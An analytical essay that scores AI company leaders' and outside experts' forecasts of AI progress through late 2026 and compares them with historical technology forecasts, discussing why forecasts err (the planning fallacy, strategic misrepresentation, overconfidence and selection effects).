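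Even if the software had been ready on time, his advice would have been doubtful. Gans cites an estimate that radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis. If AI took over all of that work, each radiologist could handle 1.5 times as many patients, so a 50% rise in demand would keep them all busy. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing and partly because AI tools make scans cheaper and faster. The American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid also pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading.

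People who cite the forecast often merge the two claims. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used it to dismiss Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI will end civilisation. According to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report, Huang described the forecast as a claim that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years. But he also said that AI now analyses medical images better than people do. If he is right, Hinton's capability claim was correct but late.

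Hinton partly conceded this in 2025, when he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (Stempniak, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). That defence fits his claim about deep learning but not his coyote remark, which was about people's jobs.

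He was franker in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), and said he had been "way early". He hadn't considered that cheaper readings would lead doctors to order more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student, a radiologist who didn't particularly like people and only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he no longer gives a date.

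## Predictions by AI company leaders since 2023

Hinton no longer gives dates, but the people who run AI companies still do. Many of their forecasts look only a year or two ahead, so some of the deadlines have already passed. The most useful forecast to examine is about computer code, because it included a number and a deadline, and several people have since checked it.

### Ninety per cent of the code

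On 10 March 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, how AI would affect jobs. He took programming as his example and said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might write practically all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

This was a bold prediction, because in February 2025 Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic's engineers accepted into the company's shared codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

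Nobody can score the twelve-month part of Amodei's forecast, because he said only that it "may" happen. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 check of the forecast by the AI safety group Redwood Research, notes that people often miss the "may". A photo caption in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) omits it, stating that AI would be writing all code within a year.

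Amodei also didn't say whose code the 90% referred to. The question had been about jobs in general, so the natural reading is the whole industry, and Fore took it to mean 90% of all code produced. Amodei later applied the figure to his own company, saying in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. When Benioff asked if that meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

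Redwood Research accepted the narrower reading and still judged that the forecast had failed. Its figures are estimates based on Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. A minority of teams had reached 90%, but AI wrote about half of the merged lines across the company. The share would have been closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code were counted, including scripts run once and thrown away, but few people count that way when they talk about how much code a programmer has written.

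Anthropic has since published or confirmed several figures:

| Date | Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | low single digits | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | about 50% | Redwood Research's estimate |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Anthropic spokesperson |
| May 2026 | more than 80% | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | more than 90% | Anthropic's filing to go public |

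The January figure comes from Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. That month Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. The May figure suggests that the spokesperson was right and Cherny was generalising from his own work. The filing dates from October 2026, and LeMagIT put its figure in the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

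Anthropic as a whole therefore passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. The slip ratios below use the full six months he forecast.

| Reading of the forecast | When AI reached 90% | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | By October 2025 | 1.2 or less |
| All code merged at Anthropic | Between May and September 2026 | 2.4 to 3.0 |
| All code written anywhere | Probably not by December 2026 | at least 3.5 |

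The second ratio would be 3.2 to 4.0 if measured against the middle of his range, four and a half months. The third row is uncertain because the broad measurements are old. Nolan cites Microsoft's figure of about 30% for April 2025 and a January 2026 study in *Science* that attributed to AI 29% of new Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Both shares have surely risen a lot since. But Anthropic's engineers had the newest models first and passed 90% only this year, so the rest of the world would have had to catch up within months.

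The first row is too generous, because Amodei narrowed his claim to particular companies and teams only after the deadline. The middle row is the most charitable reading his wording allows, and by that standard he was wrong by a factor of almost three. In early 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he still said that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also recalled making the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but he had made it about eleven months earlier.

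Amodei's critics did slightly better than he did. Redwood Research expected that reaching 90%, under a reasonable definition, would take nine to 15 months, compared with Amodei's six. It took 14 to 18 months, so the critics' forecast was also slightly too early.

The milestone does not measure how much AI raises productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that figure also measures only the quantity of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

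Amodei agrees that the share of lines of code written by AI is "a very weak criterion". In the conversation with Patel, he described a series of milestones. The first is AI writing 90% of the lines, followed by all of the lines, 90% of an engineer's whole tasks (including testing and setting up machines), all of today's tasks, and finally a 90% fall in demand for software engineers. He thinks each will happen, but people mistook his forecast about the first milestone for one about the last.

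### Other forecasts that have fallen due

Several more forecasts by AI leaders are specific enough to compare with what happened. Most of the wording here and in the next table comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection by Jessica Taylor, who scores such statements every year.

| Who and when | Forecast | State in December 2026 | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human next year" | Musk now gives the end of 2027 for a similar claim | at least 1.5 |
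| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will likely bring systems that "can figure out novel insights" | Came true | on time |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within one year | Came true by September 2026 | 1.2 or less |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, "more significant" ones in 2028 and beyond | Significant discoveries in 2026 | about 0.4 |

The last three rows all depend on results in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like this, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

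OpenAI's statement is the most interesting of the four because it was too pessimistic. The company was predicting the abilities of its own product and had commercial reasons to sound confident, yet it put significant discoveries at least two years away when they were ten months away. Although OpenAI was only "pretty confident" of 2028 and didn't rule out an earlier date, it also expected "very small discoveries" in 2026, which understates what happened.

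Less famous forecasts get left out of such collections, especially if they come true. In one rarely mentioned example, Amodei also said in the March 2025 interview that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year. A model at that level could help an unskilled person make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic applied the safeguards for that level to a new model in May 2025, as a precaution. Amodei was right, though this isn't a clean test because Anthropic itself decides when to apply the safeguards.

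Some forecasts can be checked only by the company that made them. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for a set of internal Meta projects to build coding agents. That deadline has passed, but outsiders cannot see the code.

### Forecasts still open

The bigger claims are not yet due. In this table the last date is the end of the period that each leader gave.

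| Who and when | Forecast | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence: "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | December 2026 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI may do most or all of software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months | January 2027 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | early 2027 |
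| Shane Legg, 2025 | "50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, and able to do any remote work, in two to four years | March 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, 2025 | AI that could come up with relativity from what Einstein knew is "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2030 |

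Musk's prediction of digital superintelligence will almost certainly fail. He defined it as smarter than any human at anything, and four months before the deadline, he gave the end of 2027 as the date for superhuman work on a computer.

Anthropic's forecast is harder to judge because the company defined powerful AI by several abilities. One was matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, a level AI has arguably reached in mathematics. The others included working on its own for days or weeks, using any software a person can use and operating in the physical world. Redwood Research worried in 2025 that Anthropic would not revise the forecast during 2026 even if powerful AI was clearly going to arrive late.

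Two forecasts in the table come from Anthropic in the same month and describe nearly the same thing. The company's document gave late 2026 or early 2027, while Amodei said in an interview, with 70 or 80% confidence, that it would take two, three or "maybe four years", which means March 2027 to March 2029. A scorer who uses the document will probably record a miss next spring, while one who uses the interview has to wait two more years. Amodei's dates for software engineering also vary. At Davos in January 2026 he thought the industry might be six to twelve months from AI that does the whole job, and a few weeks later he told Patel that end-to-end coding would take one or two years. He may not have meant quite the same thing both times, but critics tend to remember the shorter forecast.

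Some leaders' forecasts have been steadier. Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2028 in a 2011 interview and has kept that date for 14 years. Hassabis, who runs the same company, has a demanding test for AGI and a later date than most of his rivals. Neither has been proved right, but Legg's unchanged date differs from the forecasts for fusion and Musk's self-driving cars, where the predicted wait hardly shrank as years passed.

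### What everyone else expected

Leaders' optimism has to be judged partly against the alternative forecasts, and since 2022 outsiders have mostly done worse, by underestimating progress. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. In a forecasting contest that the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, forecasters expected the best AI model to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, but it solved 50%.

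Superforecasters did particularly badly on mathematics. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result is the only success on AI Forecast Ledger's list of settled forecasts.

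Todd's October 2026 comparison covers the latest 18 months. Much of it draws on LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer the same questions. Todd is a member of the panel. By his ranking, superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated AI progress, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
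|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion in July 2026 |
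| AI solves a problem such as the Millennium problems | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems. Task length in the third row is the time a skilled person would need to complete the task. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

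Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most of the panel, so the typical forecaster underestimated progress by even more. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath in 16 months. AI passed that score by the end of the year, a slip ratio of under 0.3. He thinks he went wrong partly because he wasn't sure the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one.

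The last row is the largest error of all. The survey in December 2024 covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and their median estimate put the event almost 30 years away. It took 21 months, which gives a slip ratio of about 0.06. The optimists missed too, but by far less. In 2024 the AI engineer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. He was nine months early, and the typical researcher was about 28 years late. (Todd was no better on this one. He had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.)

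Todd (2025) reviewed forecasts by five groups of experts and found that every group had moved its dates for AGI earlier in recent years. In large surveys by the research project AI Impacts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

### The people who got it about right

The claim in Todd's title that almost everyone underestimates AI is too strong. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast, about a year in advance, the state of AI at the end of 2025.

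| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Quantity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 1.09 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 0.76 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 0.83 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.53 |
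| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 3.2 |

These forecasters were close on the five tests, with one overestimate, two near hits and two moderate underestimates. They were an unusual group. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, they had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. So a group with views fairly similar to the company leaders' forecast the near future well, while the more cautious groups on Todd's panel did not.

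They still badly underestimated revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which listed the three companies' combined annual revenue as $4.7 billion, using a four-month-old figure for OpenAI, when it was really about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

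They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Their one large error on the optimistic side was in a forecast of public opinion, which isn't strictly a technology forecast.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, is the boldest of the detailed outside forecasts. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then far surpass people by the end of 2027. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, a slip ratio of 1.1 to 1.4, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the leading company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion. Anthropic's accounts are consistent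 with that figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion annualized.

However, the scenario's score covers only the part of the story that has already happened, which is the less dramatic part. At 70 to 90% of the forecast speed, the events forecast for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. But in the scenario, progress speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research, and nothing so far tests whether that will happen. The scenario also depicts what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, not the middle of their range. Their rough median for AI that fully automates coding was 2028 in April 2025, and later that year one of them, Eli Lifland, gave May 2031 as his own median.

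### How well Todd's ranking holds up

Todd has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for executives' hype, so a finding that nearly everyone had been too cautious vindicates him. He acknowledges this and his own misses, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that he thinks may be too high. Anyone can also check most of the numbers he uses.

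The choice of questions matters more, because test scores, mathematics and revenue are the areas in which AI has done best. Tests and mathematics have answers that a computer can verify, which makes it much easier to train AI on them. Even Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. A panel asked only about such work might have produced a different ranking.

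Other scorers, using other forecasts, got nearly the opposite result. The misses listed in AI Forecast Ledger include Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's for 2025, and Altman's about AI agents joining the workforce. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions about 2025 it scored overestimated AI. Taylor gives a likely reason, that people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot to happen. She collected bold predictions from individuals, whereas Todd compared the typical answers of whole groups. Both findings can be true, and both fit the view that leaders lean slightly optimistic and most outsiders lean pessimistic.

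The forecasts above that have come due fit Todd's range for company leaders, a slip ratio of 1 to 3, fairly well. Amodei's code forecast is near the top of the range for Anthropic as a whole, Altman's and Schmidt's are near the bottom, and OpenAI's is below it. Musk's is within the range for now, but will fall outside it if AI has not met his forecast by late 2029. Five statements, four of them from 2025, can't establish a rule, and they include only forecasts that people wrote down.

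Whether leaders are "only a little" too optimistic also depends on the horizon. At a ratio of 3, a six-month forecast comes true one year late, and a three-year forecast six years late. None of the leaders' long forecasts from this period has come due, so nobody knows whether the ratio for those will be the same, smaller or larger. Accuracy over a single year is also weak evidence of accuracy over longer periods. Epoch AI compared the respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later, and the two groups forecast 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

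Revenue forecasts offer the best comparison between leaders and outsiders because both groups have made them. Outsiders' forecasts were nearly always too low, while companies' forecasts have been more mixed. According to Patel, Amodei described Anthropic's revenue as growing tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion at the end of 2025, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. By September it had risen about sevenfold in nine months, which is faster than tenfold a year, though Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. Amodei has so far been too cautious about Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI has been too optimistic about its own. In October 2026 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

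Leaders' forecasts about work are their least tested. In January 2025, Altman wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger's verdict on this forecast is harsh, since Altman wrote "may" and AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code by that October. But the verdict is right if he meant companies in general. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

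Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs came in May 2025, when he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The host of the Big Technology Podcast (2025) opened an interview with it two months later. No such loss had happened by May 2026, the early end of that range. The late end is May 2030.

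## Why leaders' forecasts err early, and when they do not

Most of the records lean towards optimism, but a good explanation also has to account for the ones that don't. The table below compares the main cases. As before, a ratio above 1 means the forecast was optimistic.

| Who forecast | What they forecast | Direction of error | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | Nuclear capacity in 2000 | optimistic | 8 to 15 |
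| American utilities, 1965 to 1968 | Cost of a reactor | optimistic | 1.9 to 3.0 |
| Nuclear trade body, about 2000 | Nuclear capacity in 2020 | almost none | 0.99 |
| Fusion scientists and companies | Dates of machines and milestones | optimistic | 1.3 to 3.6 or more |
| Chip industry, 1992 | Dates of smaller features | slightly pessimistic | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Chip industry, 2001 and 2002 | Clock speed | optimistic | 6 to 8 |
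| Car and technology executives | Dates of driverless services | optimistic | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Cultured meat companies and researchers | Date of first sale | optimistic | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Energy specialists | Cost of clean energy | pessimistic | below 1 |
| AI scientists, 1957 to 1967 | Dates of AI abilities | optimistic | 2 to 4 |
| AI company leaders since 2023 | Dates of AI abilities | slightly optimistic | mostly 1 to 3 |
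| AI researchers and superforecasters since 2022 | AI abilities | pessimistic | mostly below 1 |

Financial stakes can't fully explain why leaders predict dates that are too early. The early AI scientists had little money at stake, yet their dates were about as wrong as those of the fusion and car companies. Chipmakers were too cautious about feature size even though they had a lot of money at stake.

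Having a stake in a technology seems to make people forecast higher than others do. The nuclear trade body expected more capacity in 2020 than the International Energy Agency did, AI company leaders have expected faster progress than superforecasters, and Musk expected far more robotaxis than a stock analyst did. The insiders were closer to the outcome in the first two cases, and the analyst was closer in the third. These are only three comparisons, but they suggest that a stake affects how high a forecast is, and that whether a high forecast turns out to be wrong depends on the technology.

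### The planning fallacy

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have nothing to sell. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the American defence research agency DARPA, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky traced this to how people plan. A planner can work through the steps of the task, which Kahneman later called the inside view, or look up how long similar tasks took, the outside view. Most people take the inside view and so commit the planning fallacy, believing that their own project will go to plan although they know that most projects like it ran late.

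The inside view misleads because each step of a plan can look safe even when the whole plan will probably run late. For example, if a plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten finish on time is only 35% (0.9¹⁰).

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis to predict how long they would need. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, a slip ratio of 1.6. Only 30% finished by their predicted date. They also estimated how long they would need if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 48.6 days, which was still a week too short, though a gap that small could be due to chance. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

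In a second experiment, ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle took 1.8 times as long as predicted. The students were 74% sure on average that they would finish their academic tasks on time, and 37% did. The researchers told some students beforehand that they would check the predictions, but this made no difference, so the students weren't just trying to look good.

In a third experiment, students said their thoughts aloud as they made a prediction. About 71% of those thoughts concerned how the work would go, 7% past projects and 3% possible problems. When students explained why earlier work had been late, they tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to recur. In a fourth experiment, the researchers made students connect their past experience to the new task, and the bias disappeared.

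These were students with small tasks, but Buehler and colleagues also cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. *Backward planning*, a later article, lists similar findings for many kinds of personal and work-related tasks. Leaders may be especially prone to the error. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) describes an experiment in which people made to feel powerful underestimated the time for a task more than others did.

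The planning fallacy explains why optimism is so common even without a financial incentive, and it fits Musk's yearly dates well. It also fits some of the pessimists. In Buehler and colleagues' last experiment, observers predicting when somebody else would finish expected the work to take longer than it did. Superforecasters judging AI companies and specialists judging solar manufacturers were similarly predicting other people's work. But the theory can't explain the largest error in the table, the Atomic Energy Commission's forecast of 1,500 GW, because the Commission was guessing how many reactors other people would buy rather than planning its own work.

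Managers can correct for the fallacy if they want to. NASA's engineers first put the cost of the Apollo moon programme at $10 billion. Their superiors objected that this assumed everything would work, so the engineers raised it to $13 billion. NASA's leaders then asked Congress for $20 billion. Flyvbjerg considers this the main reason Apollo was one of the few giant projects to finish on budget.

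### Strategic misrepresentation

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, thinks many bad forecasts are lies told to get a project approved. He calls this strategic misrepresentation. The evidence comes from *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002), which compared the final cost of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The final cost exceeded the estimate in 86% of cases, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28% after adjusting for inflation.

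They argued that honest mistakes would include both overestimates and underestimates, and would shrink as forecasters gained experience. The actual mistakes were overwhelmingly underestimates, and they were as large at the end of the century as 70 years before. In their view, forecasters had learned that they benefited from estimating low.

American transport planners, engineers and economists told the planning scholar Martin Wachs in interviews that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. A consultant told Flyvbjerg that when he once asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low, the engineer replied, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". But Wachs had only a small sample and called most of his evidence circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues said that their own study was not final proof.

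The difference between rail and road projects also suggests that promoters' incentives lower estimates. Railways exceeded their cost estimates by 45% on average and roads by 20%. American states receive most of their road money by formula, while rail projects have to compete for approval, so a low estimate helps a railway's promoters more. But railways may also be harder to estimate, so the difference doesn't settle the matter.

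Kahneman and Dan Lovallo replied that Flyvbjerg had assumed people learn from their mistakes, which they often don't. The students in the thesis experiments are a good example, since students at the same university reported finishing about two thirds of their earlier projects late. Access Magazine (2016) offered an explanation between lying and innocent error, in which promoters convince themselves that a project is right and then subconsciously produce figures that justify it.

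Other critics reject the whole framework. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, argued that the case for the planning fallacy in transport rests on flawed methods, and TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* reports that two of them saw no evidence that either delusion or deception was the main cause of the rises. Critics have long objected that projects grow after approval. Los Angeles, for instance, added better crossings and pavements to a light railway, so the final bill was for a different project from the one in the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that promoters often leave such things out at first because they cost money.

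Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both causes operate. They expected lying to matter more as the stakes and political pressure rise. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

Nuclear fission provides a rough test of whether low cost forecasts are deliberate. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarises Flyvbjerg's view that sellers knowingly understate costs to win orders. A seller gains from this only if the customer pays the overrun. General Electric and Westinghouse had to pay the overruns on their fixed-price reactors themselves, so they lacked the main reason to lie, but they still badly underestimated the cost.

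Transport forecasts are also biased when projects are privately financed. The Cato Institute's *Transportation cost benefit analysis can be highly misleading* cites a review of 100 privately financed toll roads, tunnels and bridges, whose promoters overestimated traffic by 23% on average. The Cato Institute suggests they did so to attract capital, which is also a motive for a start-up announcing a launch date. A sincere forecaster and a dishonest one would publish the same date, so we can't distinguish them from the figures alone.

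### Overconfident executives

For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from 2001 to 2011. They asked what the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, would return over the next year. Each executive also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one in ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36.3% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

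The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, compared with 42.2 points for the equivalent range in the historical record. Executives who were too sure about the stock market were also too sure about their own firms' projects, and their firms tended to invest and borrow more. Experience helped only a little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up by Graham, Harvey and Payne, found that finance chiefs widened their ranges after a miss, but not enough.

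There is good evidence that ordinary managers are overconfident without being optimistic. In *The micro and macro of managerial beliefs*, Barrero (2022) found that American managers' forecasts of their own sales growth were right on average, but that they underestimated how much sales would vary. The survey was confidential, according to an earlier version of the study. Managers may be more candid when nobody will publish their answers, or they may be better at forecasting sales, which they see every month, than at predicting when something will be invented.

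Barrero also found that managers expect recent changes to continue, so they were too optimistic after good news and too pessimistic after bad news. Official forecasts for nuclear power followed this pattern over a much longer period. They rose sharply during the ordering boom of 1966 and 1967, and fell below the actual figures in the pessimistic years after Chernobyl. Expecting recent changes to continue is the only one of the four causes that explains errors in both directions in the same industry.

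A range that is too narrow can still make forecasts too optimistic if things can go much more wrong than right. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, reports that 18% of IT projects exceed their budgets by more than half, and that these projects overrun by 447% on average. Even if every other project met its budget exactly, the average overrun would be about 80% (0.18 × 447%). A manager who plans for a normal project and ignores the disasters will usually be nearly right, but much too optimistic on average.

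### The selection of optimists

Unbiased forecasters can still produce a biased record. Suppose that seven proposed tunnels would each cost $100 million, and that honest engineers estimate them at $70, $80, $90, $100, $110, $120 and $130 million. The estimates are right on average. If the government builds the three with the lowest estimates, it expects to pay an average of $80 million each but pays $100 million, an overrun of 25%. If it builds only the one with the lowest estimate, the overrun is 43%.

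Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that when decision-makers choose projects partly by their forecasts, the forecasts for the chosen projects will tend to be too optimistic even if nobody lies, and that tougher competition increases this bias. They then simulated the choice of 100 projects from 461 that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan, and found that plausible errors could produce large overruns. This undermines Flyvbjerg's inference that one-sided errors are a sign of lying, although Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that lying occurs. Similarly, the fusion companies that investors choose to fund will probably tend to be those whose dates are too early, even if every founder is honest.

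Companies may select their leaders in a similar way. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers take big risks and end up either at the top or out of a job, while cautious ones stay in the middle. That would explain why the people who make public forecasts are bolder than the managers in Barrero's survey, but nobody has tested the theory on technology founders.

People also choose whether to make a forecast. The futurist Anders Sandberg saw the poor record of cultured meat predictions and suspected that pessimists were missing from it. Someone who thinks a technology is impossible or irrelevant has little reason to predict when it will arrive, and someone who thinks it is far off may be too unsure of the date to give one.

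We can use surveys to check whether published forecasts are too optimistic because pessimists stay silent, since surveys collect answers from people who would not have published a forecast. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, three in five were still too optimistic about human-level AI, so the silence of pessimists does not explain all the optimism of that period. But recent surveys of AI researchers, and the surveys of energy specialists, erred on the pessimistic side. Differences in who chooses to publish therefore seem to explain much of the optimism in published forecasts, at least where the people surveyed had no product of their own to plan.

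### Forecasts that help to bring themselves about

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts by attracting money and staff, or by giving suppliers a date to have their parts ready. The chip roadmaps, which were partly targets, did both. A forecast can also hinder what it predicts, as Manheim feared for cultured meat.

A date seems to speed up work more when somebody enforces it. A chipmaker that missed a roadmap date lost sales to its rivals, whereas Musk suffered little for missing his dates. The thesis researchers' second experiment also suggests this. Of the students, 62 had a deadline set by somebody else. On average, they predicted they would finish in 5.9 days, had a deadline 12.9 days away, and finished in 11.0. Their finishing times followed the deadlines closely (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), but their predictions hardly did (0.23). Bigger tasks probably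 had later deadlines, which accounts for some of the link between deadlines and finishing times.

A forecast may fail to fulfill itself because the funding doesn't come, as with the 1976 fusion plan, or because money can't quickly solve the remaining technical problem. Chipmakers could not overcome the heat limit on clock speeds by spending more, and self-driving companies spent billions but still had to find rare driving situations one by one.

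An optimistic forecast can contribute to its own failure. Low price forecasts set off the American rush for reactors in 1966 and 1967, but the rush helped to delay the plants, and the reactors did not come at the forecast prices. Access Magazine describes something similar in public works, where projects go ahead on momentum once politicians and the media accept the forecasts as facts. So even when an optimistic forecast gets a technology built, the technology may arrive late or cost more than promised.

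### What separates the accurate forecasts from the bad ones

The difference with the broadest support between forecasts that erred early and those that did not is whether forecasters had a long measured trend to work from. They did well, or erred on the cautious side, with chip features, solar panels and batteries, and both Kahn and Wiener's list and the American army's study scored much higher on computing and communications than on other subjects. All of these technologies had decades of steady measurements. Fusion power, cultured meat and human-level AI had none when forecasters set dates for them, because they did not yet exist as products.

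Extending trends also produced two of the worst errors in the table. Forecasters projected that decades of steady growth in clock speeds and electricity demand would continue, but growth in both slowed within a few years. Engineers knew why clock speeds might stall, which suggests checking what a trend depends on before extending it. But this check can mislead, because engineers also knew why chips might stop shrinking, and chips kept shrinking.

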